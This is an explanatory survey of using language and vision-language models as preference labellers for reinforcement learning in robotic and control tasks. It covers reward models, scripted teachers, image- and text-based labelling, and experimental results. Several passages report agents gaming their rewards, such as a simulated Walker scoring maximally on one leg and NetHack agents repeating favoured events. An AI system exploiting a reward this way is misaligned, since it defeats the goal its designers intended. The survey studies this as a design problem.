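# Language models as preference labellers for reinforcement learning in robotic and control tasks

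## Learning a reward from comparisons, and replacing the human who makes them

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots and simulated bodies from comparisons. A judge looks at two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses many of these choices to work out a numerical measure of success, and the machine practises until it scores well. For most of the method's history, the judge was a person or a short script that stood in for one. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models as judges, as well as vision-language models, which also take images or video as input.

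Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step, an agent (the program that controls the robot) receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action using its policy, the rule that turns states into actions. It then receives a number, the reward, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The return is the sum of rewards over time, $R=\sum_k \gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward defines the task, so a badly chosen reward produces a badly behaved robot even if the learning algorithm is good.

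### Why rewards are hard to write

In a board game the reward can be a point for winning, but a robot's reward has to be computed from sensor readings, which may not be available. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists equipment that earlier projects installed to get them: accelerometers to detect a door opening, thermal cameras to follow a pour, and motion capture to track objects. A reward given only on success is simple to write but often too rare to learn from, so designers add terms for partial progress and weight them by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts from the researchers behind eight self-driving publications of how they had arrived at their rewards. In all eight cases, they had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. *RDA* (2026) still describes hand-made robot rewards as slow to produce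 and brittle.

Agents also find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking. One example comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, or DMControl, a collection of simulated bodies such as a walker, a cheetah and a humanoid, with tasks like standing, walking and running. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, remark on how easily a task admits "cheats", and they ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the designs until they were satisfied. Their two-legged Walker earns reward for an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed, but no reward term concerns its legs. When Lee and colleagues trained an agent on that reward for the PEBBLE paper, the Walker reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 comparisons from a human, they trained a Walker that used both legs.

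A reward can also fail after training, in situations its designer didn't consider. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers check that a reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind, but the same reward may lead to undesirable behaviour on a new type of terrain.

One way round this is to demonstrate the task, but a person cannot easily show how a machine with many joints and a non-human shape should move. Another is to grade behaviour with numbers, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also fitted the reward to exact totals from the simulator, which removed human inconsistency, but the results on simulated robots were still much worse than with comparisons, probably because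 the totals vary so much in scale.

### The training loop

Most of the language-model work described in later sections keeps PEBBLE's training procedure but has a language model make the comparisons instead of a human. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores each transition (state, action, next state and predicted reward) in a replay buffer.
2. At intervals the program takes segments from the stored experience and draws pairs of them. A segment is a short stretch of behaviour: one second of video in PEBBLE's trials with people, sometimes a single image in later work.
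3. A labeller compares the two segments and answers "first", "second" or "no preference". The recorded answer is the preference label. If the labeller finds the pair impossible to compare, the program throws it away.
4. The program fits a reward model to the labels collected so far. This is a neural network that takes a state and action and outputs a number.
5. The program goes back through the whole replay buffer and replaces every stored reward with the new model's prediction.
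6. The learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, and the cycle begins again.

"Off-policy" algorithms reuse old experience many times, so they need much less simulation. But the rewards attached to that experience came from earlier, worse versions of the reward model, and mixing them makes learning unstable. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing "on-policy" algorithms, which discard old experience and therefore need far more simulation. The fifth step, relabelling, removes the instability by updating the old rewards, which takes little extra computation. Lee and colleagues report that relabelling significantly improved PEBBLE's performance on a four-legged walking task.

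PEBBLE also adds an exploration stage before the first label. An untrained agent moves at random, which gives a labeller little basis for preferring one movement to another. During this stage (10,000 time steps in the experiments), the agent therefore maximises a substitute reward, $\log\lVert s_t-s_t^k\rVert$, the log of the distance between the current state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states already stored. This rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first pairs give the labeller something to judge.

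The program can choose which pairs to show at random, or it can pick those on which several reward models disagree or those to which the reward model gives near-even odds. In PEBBLE, the selective methods helped on the four-legged body but not on the simpler Walker and Cheetah. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement worsened performance on some tasks.

To get from labels to numbers, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for extracting scores from paired comparisons. It treats the chance that the labeller prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^2$ as a function of the predicted rewards $\hat r$, summed over each segment:

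$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

If the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for the first segment and 1.0 for the second, the probability of preferring the first is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1})=7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds of a win.

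Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the labels. Write a label as $y=(y_1,y_2)$, with $(1,0)$ for "first", $(0,1)$ for "second" and $(0.5,0.5)$ for a tie. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y)}\Big(y_1\log P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+y_2\log P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big)$$

In the example, a label of "first" gives a loss of $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31, and the update slightly widens the gap between the two sums. A label of "second" gives a loss of 1.31, and the update is 2.7 times as strong in the opposite direction. The loss is the same whether a surprising label is correct or mistaken, so a wrong label on a pair that the model already ranks correctly changes the reward more than a right one.

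Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, since people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the choice. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%, which limits the effect of a single mistaken label. PEBBLE's formula, which later papers mostly copied, leaves out this adjustment.

A label also covers a whole segment, while the reward model has to score each step, so the steps responsible for the preference must be inferred from many overlapping comparisons. Longer segments give the labeller more context. In the 2017 experiments, a longer clip was more useful for training the reward model than a single frame, though less useful per frame, and the team chose clips of one to two seconds.

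The reward model needs new labels throughout the agent's training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start, they covered only the agent's early behaviour, and the agent moved on to situations the labels didn't cover. In the video game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

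### People, and the script that replaced them

Earlier in the 2010s, Akrour and colleagues, and separately Wilson and colleagues, had built systems that learned from ranked behaviour, but only for small problems and with hand-chosen features instead of a neural network. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the method up. They hired contractors to compare pairs of clips, giving them a one- or two-sentence description of each task. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human labels came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the task's own reward. Atari games took 5,500 labels, and the results were more mixed. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no existing reward, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

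PEBBLE then lowered the number of labels needed. On three locomotion tasks, 1,400 labels were enough for it to match an agent with direct access to the reward, whereas a modernised version of the 2017 method could not match its own counterpart with reward access even with 2,100. Between 50 and 200 comparisons from a person were enough to teach new behaviours, such as a four-legged body waving a front leg.

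Both papers have limited evidence from human feedback, though. In the 2017 paper, each curve for human labels on the robot tasks came from a single run, compared with five for the other conditions, and the authors gave the feedback for two of those tasks and for all the novel behaviours. The human trainers in the PEBBLE paper were also its authors, and its 1,400 labels came from a program rather than people.

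That program is the scripted teacher, which some papers call an oracle. It first appears in the 2017 paper as a point of comparison. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, defines it as a teacher that adds up the true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. The true reward here is the reward function supplied with a simulated task, which the agent never sees. A scripted teacher answers immediately and costs nothing. It also lets researchers measure the result exactly, by checking how much true reward the trained agent collects.

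People are slow and expensive labellers. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the same run's computing. A benchmark needs many tasks, several methods and about ten repetitions of each, and every change to an algorithm requires fresh labels because the new agent behaves differently. Using a script to label avoids this expense and delay. Most existing work on preference-based learning does so, according to *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

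A scripted teacher needs the very reward that the method is meant to do without. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, say that this reliance undermines the original intent of the field. That seems too strong as a criticism of benchmarking, which needs a known reward to check results against, but it is right about deployment, where no such reward exists. A scripted teacher also inherits any faults in the reward it uses. The one-legged Walker had the maximum score, so a scripted teacher working from the same reward could never have preferred a two-legged walk, whereas the 200 human comparisons corrected the gait.

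A script that never errs is also a poor model of a person, so B-Pref includes teachers with deliberate faults. One adds uniform noise by flipping its answer on a random 10% of pairs. Another draws its answer from the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true reward, with a setting $\beta$ that runs from random choice at 0 to perfect consistency at infinity. This teacher errs mostly on close pairs. At $\beta=1$, for example, it answers correctly 73% of the time when the true reward sums are 2.0 and 1.0. Other teachers skip a pair when neither segment earns enough reward, declare a tie when the sums are similar, or put more weight on the end of the clip. PEBBLE and the 2017 method both performed well with skips and ties. On the four-legged task, teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties even produced better results than one that had to answer every pair. Both methods often performed badly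 when some labels were wrong.

These teachers became standard. *RIME* (2024), which introduces a method for learning from unreliable labels, evaluates it with the perfect teacher, the one that declares ties and the one that flips answers. Later sections consider whether a language model's mistakes resemble random flips.

The true reward depends on the simulator. In DMControl, nearly all rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and episodes last 1,000 steps, so a perfect score is 1,000. Meta-World, the most common test bed for robot arms in this literature, has 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated Sawyer arm, such as closing a drawer, pressing a button or sweeping a block into a hole. *Relay Policy Learning* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) introduced Franka Kitchen, where a robot with nine degrees of freedom faces a microwave, a kettle, a light switch, cabinets and a stove, and has several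 household tasks to do in one episode.

The scripted teacher in Meta-World compares segments using hand-written rewards, and these have changed. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that a second set of rewards had at some point overwritten the first without documentation. For picking up an object and placing it, the old reward reached around 1,200 per step, while the new one has a maximum of 10. The same learning algorithm could succeed on 26% of trials across ten tasks under the old rewards and 74% under the new. Two such rewards may rank some pairs of segments differently, so a label that disagrees with the scripted teacher may still agree with another reward design.

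### Labels from language models

The idea of using a language model in place of both the person and the script came from work on chatbots. Developers had already applied the 2017 method to language models in what is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two written answers and a reward model learns from their choices. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced people with a language model for part of the labelling. To train an assistant to avoid harmful answers, they generated two responses to a prompt and asked a language model to choose between them in a multiple-choice question that included one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. The model's answer became the label, and the rest of the training pipeline was unchanged. The final data held 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by the model and 135,296 helpfulness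 comparisons made by people.

Bai and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to each option as the training target, so a 60–40 judgement entered the loss as 60–40. This worked much better than rounding the probabilities to 1 and 0. When the model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities bunched at the extremes, and the team had to restrict them to the range from 40% to 60%. Two of the main methods for control tasks, one by Tu and colleagues and the other, *RL-VLM-F*, by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), instead ask for a single discrete answer, so a guess that passes their filters carries as much weight as a confident judgement.

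*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reported that labels from an off-the-shelf language model gave results comparable to human labels in summarising and dialogue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this substitution as replacing the probability that a human prefers the first answer with the probability that the AI does. The survey then raises the questions of how closely the two probabilities match and how the AI's bias affects later learning. Both questions apply unchanged to robots.

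Language models have also been used to produce rewards without comparisons. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) had a model supply the reward directly. Eureka had a model write the reward as code, trained agents on each version, and had the model improve the best one. Tu and colleagues object that writing code requires access to the simulator's program, and that testing each version takes several complete training runs. Preference labels require neither access to that program nor these repeated runs. In its pseudocode, RL-VLM-F follows essentially the same loop as PEBBLE, but queries a vision-language model instead of a human.

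A chatbot's two answers are already text, which is what the labeller was trained on. A robot's motion is a table of joint angles and positions, or a sequence of frames, so somebody must decide what to show the labeller. Wang and colleagues use images in RL-VLM-F because the state of a folded cloth is hard to describe in words. But images leave out other information. A still of a gripper near an object does not show whether the arm is approaching or moving away, and PrefCLM adds that images without the underlying actions may miss how smooth a movement is. A human labeller can see both the direction and the smoothness of a movement in a one-second clip.

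The behaviour being compared is also worse in control tasks. Bai and colleagues compared responses from a model that already wrote fluent English, whereas the early pairs in control come from an agent that can barely move, and often both segments show failures. Control tasks use far fewer labels, hundreds or thousands compared with 182,831 in Constitutional AI, so errors are less likely to average out. Each batch of labels also shapes the behaviour from which the next batch is drawn.

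Machine labels are easier to check in simulated robotics than in chatbots. A simulator comes with a true reward, so researchers can hide it from the labeller, run the scripted teacher on the same pairs and count how often the two agree. No formula determines which of two chatbot replies is less harmful, so a label there can only be checked against another opinion.

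## Labelling from images

The most direct way to show a robot's behaviour to a vision-language model is to send it pictures. RL-VLM-F (Wang et al., 2024) set the pattern for this approach. The user supplies only a one-sentence description of the goal and a camera view of the scene, and the system then trains using PEBBLE's loop. Later image-based systems mostly reuse RL-VLM-F's prompts or use it as a baseline.

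### From two frames to a label

Only the goal sentence in the prompts changes from task to task. For Meta-World's drawer task it is "to open the drawer", and for sweeping a block into a hole it is "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole".

While the agent trains, the program saves a camera image at every step. It periodically picks two of these images at random and queries the model in two stages.

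1. The analysis prompt contains both images and three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The model replies in free text.
2. The labelling prompt repeats the questions along with the model's reply and requests a single number. This is 0 if the first image achieves the goal better, 1 if the second does, and −1 if the text is unsure or finds no difference.

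The second prompt needs no images, and Wang and colleagues point out that a text-only model could handle it. Any detail the model leaves out of its first-stage description therefore cannot affect the label.

The program discards every pair labelled −1. This label covers both "equally good" and "cannot tell", so some genuine ties are discarded too. This seems to do little harm. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained policies with and without the pairs their model had labelled equal, which made up 3% to 36% of the labels, depending on the task. Leaving them out raised the average success rate on each of the four tasks by one to five percentage points.

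The remaining labels train the reward model, an image network that takes one frame and outputs a number. Since each segment is a single frame, each sum in the Bradley-Terry formula has only one term. RL-VLM-F removes the hand-written reward, but its policy still relies on the simulator, rather than images, for the positions of the gripper, the objects and the goal.

On the robot-arm tasks, RL-VLM-F requests 40 labels every 4,000 steps. Machine labels at this rate are cheap but slow. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, reran RL-VLM-F on ten tasks and found that a run averaged $0.79 in model fees and took 6.7 hours, compared with about one hour for the learning algorithm alone.

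### What the 2024 experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested seven tasks. One was CartPole, a classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Three came from Meta-World: opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal (Soccer) and sweeping a cube into a hole (Sweep Into). The other three came from SoftGym, a simulator for cloth, rope and liquids: folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Google's Gemini-Pro labelled six of the tasks. It did poorly on cloth folding, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4V for that task, where a usage quota limited them to 500 labels.

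The main baseline was the same algorithm trained on a scripted teacher's labels. Averaged over five runs per task, RL-VLM-F matched or beat this baseline on six of the seven tasks and fell short only on the cloth task. These results measure how well the finished policies performed, not how often the model's labels agreed with the scripted teacher's. A separate check of the labels found many wrong answers and non-answers, mostly on pairs of similar images.

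On Sweep Into, the policy trained on the model's labels did better than the one trained on the scripted teacher's. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is Meta-World's reward, which gives a bonus for grasping the cube even though the robot can sweep it into the hole without grasping it. If so, the goal sentence described the task better than the hand-written reward did.

Results were more mixed in later reruns of RL-VLM-F. Ni and colleagues used a newer labeller, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 5,000 labels per Meta-World task. RL-VLM-F ended training with 100% success on the drawer task, 80% on Soccer and 58% on Sweep Into. On four tasks not in the original paper, it reached 73% for hammering a nail, 72% for turning a dial, 15% for inserting a peg and 0% for pressing a button. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same labeller and reported 100% on all six of their control and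 manipulation tasks, including Sweep Into.

Much of that disagreement may come from how the two teams measured success. Ni and colleagues reported success at the end of training, while Chen and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, tested on five episodes. A policy that learned the task and later lost it would count as a success by Chen and colleagues' measure but a failure by Ni and colleagues'. Ni and colleagues do describe RL-VLM-F's reward learning as unstable.

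### Comparisons work better than scores

A vision-language model can also supply a reward without comparing anything. *VLM-RM* (2023) did this with CLIP, a model that converts images and sentences into vectors, so that a picture and its description end up close together. The user writes a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the reward for an image $I$ and a sentence $\ell$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

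$$r(I,\ell)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(\ell)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(\ell)\rVert}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text networks. The method needs no labels and no reward model, but it works badly for manipulation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rewards from CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, solved only CartPole. Ni and colleagues found an average success rate of 4.8% for CLIP across seven Meta-World tasks, compared with 56.8% for RL-VLM-F. Chen and colleagues attribute CLIP's poor results to a lack of granularity, because the score hardly changes with the small visual differences that separate one stage of a task from the next.

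Wang and colleagues also asked the same vision-language models that produced the preference labels to score single images from 0 to 1, and trained a reward model to reproduce the scores. This did worse than comparisons on all seven tasks. On the drawer task, the learned reward stayed at zero throughout, probably because the labeller had given nearly every image a 0, so a model that always output zero fitted the data well. Comparisons may have worked better because the labeller can still rank two poor attempts if one drawer is slightly further open than the other.

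Along a recording of an expert completing the task, the reward learned from comparisons rose overall but with many dips. It peaked at the point of greatest progress on the drawer and Soccer tasks, but not on Sweep Into. The learned reward was still good enough to train a successful policy.

The two-stage prompt also helped. When Wang and colleagues merged the stages so that the model gave its label immediately, success fell on three of the four tasks they tried. They used models from 2023 and 2024, and the result has not been reproduced with a more recent labeller.

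### Preparing the picture

RL-VLM-F gave its labeller images that differed from ordinary views of a robot at work. For the Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues made the arm transparent, so the images showed a drawer sliding open by itself. They also moved the camera to put the target object near the centre of the frame and started each episode with the gripper close to that object. The SoftGym tasks also began partway through, with the robot already holding the cloth by its corner or the rope by both ends. In the water task, the glass could move only along a line.

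The reward model learns from the same images as the labeller. With the arm invisible, every frame before the gripper touches the object looks the same, so the reward cannot guide the gripper towards the drawer handle. Starting the gripper next to the handle greatly reduces this problem, but it also removes part of the task. Wang and colleagues report no run with the arm left visible, so readers cannot tell how much the preparation contributed.

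*VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) used less favourable images of the same three Meta-World tasks. The arm started in random positions and was sometimes out of view. With GPT-4o as the labeller, a baseline that used RL-VLM-F's prompts succeeded less than half the time. The two papers also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the preparation matters.

In a simulator, one setting makes the robot arm transparent. With a real camera, someone would have to remove the arm from each image, which Wang and colleagues suggest doing with inpainting software. They also limit the method to tasks where a person could judge success from an image or a sequence of images. A single image can show whether a drawer is open, but not whether a robot walks well.

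### What one frame leaves out

Some tasks depend on the direction of movement, which a still image hides. Chen and colleagues built a small test case, RingWorld, in which the agent must keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Suppose the loop passes through points A, B and C. A reward based on single frames would have to satisfy

$$r(A)<r(B)<r(C)<r(A)$$

which is impossible. Whatever values the reward model assigns, some point has the highest reward, and the agent does best by staying there. Agents trained on such a reward failed in RingWorld.

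To address this, Chen and colleagues use a second network to compare the current frame with one from 16 steps earlier and estimate the probability that the later frame is better. The agent earns +1 for apparent progress, −1 for apparent regress and 0 if the network is unsure or gives inconsistent answers when the program swaps the frames. With this reward, the agent learned to go round the loop. The labeller still compares single images because they consider vision-language models less reliable with video or long image sequences in complex scenes.

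Singh and colleagues kept the single image but drew the movement onto it. Their program projects the gripper's recorded positions into the camera's view and draws the path over the final frame, with a line that darkens from yellow as time passes. The path distinguishes a direct movement from a long detour that ends in the same place, which the final frame alone cannot do. On pairs with nearly identical final frames, label accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, excluding pairs on which the model gave no preference. Success on the Meta-World tasks also rose, to around 80%, but they had changed the reward model's training at the same time, so the gain cannot be attributed to the drawings alone.

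Other teams send several frames. Luu and colleagues chose the first, middle and last frame of each segment because they judged that one frame showed too little of the behaviour and 30 made each query much slower. Even with three frames, 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours. Their policies, trained directly on the labels without a reward model, succeeded on 70% of trials across four tasks, compared with 62% for RL-VLM-F's reward learning and 78% for a version with scripted-teacher labels. RL-VLM-F used the same three-frame labels in this comparison, so the eight-point gain over it comes from the training method, not the extra frames.

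Ni and colleagues did test labels from video directly against labels from single images. Their labeller received a few frames from each clip, along with pictures of the starting position and the goal:

| What the labeller saw | Correct | Incorrect | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| Video frames | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

Video mainly helped the labeller express a preference on pairs it had previously skipped. When it expressed a preference, it was right 77% of the time with video and 73% with single images. The video prompt also told the model to compare every frame, which may account for some of the improvement.

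Better labels don't always produce better policies. A reward model trained on Ni and colleagues' video labels alone averaged 42% success on the seven Meta-World tasks, compared with 57% for RL-VLM-F, though apparently with only a tenth as many labels. They reached 99% only after adding a second reward, which a language model wrote as code. Their reward model also still scores one frame at a time, so it cannot represent how the arm is moving, even when that is why the labeller preferred a clip.

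Video can also be of little help to the labeller. *DAPPER* (2025) used GPT-5 to compare videos of robot behaviour, with a third video for reference, and found that its labels were only about 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The model also tended to avoid the "Can't decide" option, even on clips that were hard to tell apart.

### Ranking several frames at once

Preference-based learning uses pairs partly because people find longer lists hard to rank when the items look alike. A vision-language model can rank several images in one query, without fatigue. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026) tested whether such rankings are a better source of reward than pairs. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, to rank three, four or five frames at a time.

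A ranking needs a different formula from a pairwise choice. The Plackett-Luce model treats it as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best of all $K$ segments, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of the choices:

$$P[\sigma^{(1)}\succ\cdots\succ\sigma^{(K)}]=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp \hat r(\sigma^{(j)})}$$

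Suppose three frames have predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The first frame ranks above the other two with probability $7.39/(7.39+2.72+1)$, or 67%, and the second ranks above the third with probability $2.72/(2.72+1)$, or 73%. Multiplying these gives a 49% chance of the full ranking. With two frames, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. As before, training adjusts the reward model to make the observed rankings more probable.

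The same ranking can train an ordinary pairwise reward model. Three ranked frames contain three pairs, four contain six and five contain ten, and the Bradley-Terry loss can treat each pair as a separate label. Katkuri and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the full ranking uses the data more efficiently than separate pairs. They tested both versions, RL-VLM-F, and a simpler method that labels each pair with a single prompt.

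Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and the first 9,000 were exploration without labels. After that, the program issued four queries every 500 steps. This is close to the rate in RL-VLM-F's original 2024 settings, but those allowed up to 20,000 labels on Meta-World tasks, while each run here ended after 728 queries. Katkuri and colleagues repeated every configuration with five random seeds and tested each final policy on 20 episodes. The table gives the average success rate, with the standard error across seeds.

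| Source of the reward | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking, 3 frames | 74 ± 11% | 40 ± 16% | 22 ± 6% |
| Full ranking, 4 frames | 86 ± 4% | 48 ± 19% | 41 ± 18% |
| Full ranking, 5 frames | 81 ± 10% | 54 ± 13% | 26 ± 6% |
| Ranking split into pairs, 3 frames | 83 ± 3% | 44 ± 19% | 36 ± 13% |
| Ranking split into pairs, 4 frames | 84 ± 9% | 52 ± 16% | 45 ± 8% |
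| Ranking split into pairs, 5 frames | 89 ± 7% | 47 ± 22% | 7 ± 4% |
| Single pairs, one prompt | 89 ± 5% | 39 ± 21% | 38 ± 16% |
| RL-VLM-F (single pairs, two prompts) | 92 ± 5% | 39 ± 16% | 28 ± 12% |
| Scripted teacher | 86 ± 10% | 100 ± 0% | 88 ± 8% |

On Drawer Open, RL-VLM-F scored higher than the scripted teacher, 92% to 86%, but the difference comes from one bad run by the scripted teacher. Its five seeds scored 100%, 90%, 95%, 100% and 45%. On the other two tasks, the image-based methods did much worse than the scripted teacher. Their best score was 54% on Door Close, against 100% for the scripted teacher, and 45% on Button Press, against 88%. Results also varied widely between seeds, with RL-VLM-F's runs on Door Close ranging from 0% to 95%.

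With this much variation, the experiment could not show which way of using a ranking works better. Katkuri and colleagues ran nine tests comparing full rankings with split rankings, one for each length on each task. Only the test with five frames on Button Press gave a p-value below 0.05, with the full ranking scoring 26% and the split version 7% (p = 0.045). Correcting for multiple tests raised that p-value to 0.405. The two-stage prompt used by RL-VLM-F shows no clear advantage here either. It scored 92%, 39% and 28% on the three tasks, while the single-prompt method scored 89%, 39% and 38% with half as many calls to the model.

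The choice of frames may matter more than the formula. In a smaller experiment on Drawer Open, the labeller ranked only one set of three frames every 500 steps. With randomly chosen frames, the success rate averaged 27% over three seeds. With frames chosen to show different stages of the task, it averaged 93%. The true gain is probably smaller, because two further seeds with random frames reached 85% and 80%. Still, all three runs with varied frames reached at least 80%, using 182 queries each.

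The method still needed a lot of preparation in this study, even with a 2026 model. Katkuri and colleagues made the robot transparent and chose a camera position for each task. They had to try several tasks and camera settings to find combinations that worked, and the models they tried did especially poorly with grasping. The labelling instructions were also far more specific than the goal sentences of 2024. For Button Press, the labeller had to rank images mainly by the length of grey shaft visible between the button's cap and its box, and use the robot's fingertip position only to break ties. Someone had to work out that the shaft was what to measure, which is close to designing a reward by hand.

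In preliminary trials, a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, produced a success rate of 0% on Reach, a task in which the arm only has to move its gripper to a target point. Reach has no object to move, so the labeller would have had nothing to judge if the arm was transparent. Katkuri and colleagues don't say whether they made the arm visible for these trials.

### Images from physical robots

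On a physical robot, an untrained policy can break things or hurt someone. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning from a fixed set of recordings. It normally needs a reward for every recorded step, and a vision-language model can help add these rewards afterwards. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied RL-VLM-F in this way to a robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm.

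The experiment used 485 recordings from an earlier study with human participants, in which an imperfect policy had sometimes failed. GPT-4o labelled 4,000 pairs of camera images with the two-stage prompt. The reward model and the policy used point clouds, which are sets of 3D points from a depth camera, because a garment's shape is hard to describe as a simple list of positions. The image labels could still train the reward model because they apply to moments in the recording, whichever sensor the model uses. The reward model then gave every recorded step a reward, and the policy was trained on the recordings with these rewards.

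Venkataraman and colleagues tested the policy on a manikin and on a robot arm standing in for a human arm, with three garments and five trials for each. They compared it with 3D Diffusion Policy, which imitates the recorded actions without any reward. On the manikin, both policies covered about 90% of the arm. On the robot arm, whose shape was unlike anything in the recordings, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels covered 83% on average, while the imitation policy covered 32%. The imitation policy kept pushing forward instead of following the forearm, and the sleeve got stuck.

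The labels may not account for all of that gap. In simulation, the team ran a control that replaced the labels with the same reward at every step. On drawer recordings from a half-trained policy, this control succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 85% using the model's labels. The labels made a large difference only on recordings of random movement, where the success rate was 91% with the labels and 19% with the control. The dressing experiment had no such control, so some of the improvement over imitation could come from the offline learning algorithm.

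Real images also caused labelling errors. From some camera angles, the model failed to detect that the robot was still holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed. Early in a recording, progress was often too slight to see. The model once described a hanger that wasn't there. Frames taken close together produced unreliable labels, so the team compared only frames separated by a minimum number of steps.

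Luu and colleagues then tested two simpler tasks on a real Sawyer arm, lifting a banana from a plate and opening a drawer. They recorded 100 episodes by remote control, about 60% of them successful, and had Gemini label 1,000 pairs. Over ten trials per task, the policy trained on CLIP's similarity score failed completely, while both methods that used preference labels learned the tasks. The one without a reward model did best. In simulation, on recordings with a similar success rate, CLIP had come within about two percentage points of RL-VLM-F, so its failure on the real arm would have been hard to predict from the offline simulations.

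Image labels can also be used for reward shaping, which adds guidance to a reward the task already has. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with labelled image pairs.

Ni and colleagues instead trained policies in simulation and ran them unchanged on a real UR5 arm, with 20 trials per task. RL-VLM-F's policy opened the drawer in 65% of real trials, down from 100% in simulation, and its success at hammering fell from 50% to 35%. Their own method, which adds a coded reward, succeeded in 90% of real trials with the drawer and 80% with the hammer. The robot located objects by markers attached to them, and the labeller was given only simulated images with the arm removed.

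## Labelling from text descriptions of motion, and combining text with images

A language model can judge behaviour without images if a program first describes the behaviour in text. The text may be a caption of an event, a list of coordinates or a log of sensor readings. It can give direction and speed, which a still image does not show, but it includes only what the program was designed to record.

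### Captions from a video game

This approach started with NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of monster types and a new set of levels each game. Between 10% and 20% of its screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) treated these messages as captions and had a language model compare them.

They first recorded agents playing at many stages of training. They then gave Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, pairs of messages from these recordings and prompted it to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, discuss both messages, and choose the first, the second or neither. They used these labels to train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and trained a new agent on its output. The language model did not need to interpret the map or controls, because the agent learned those by trial and error.

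Klissarov and colleagues adjusted the reward before using it. They removed values below a threshold to reduce noise from bad labels. They also divided each message's reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game, so a second appearance earned an eighth as much as the first. Without this division, an agent could do well by repeating one favoured event.

An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down to levels it was too weak to survive, while the other fought more monsters, gained experience and lived longer. Small additions to the prompt also changed the agent's behaviour. Telling the labeller to prefer agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold, and telling it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills. Telling it to prefer going down the dungeon led to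 only 17% more descents.

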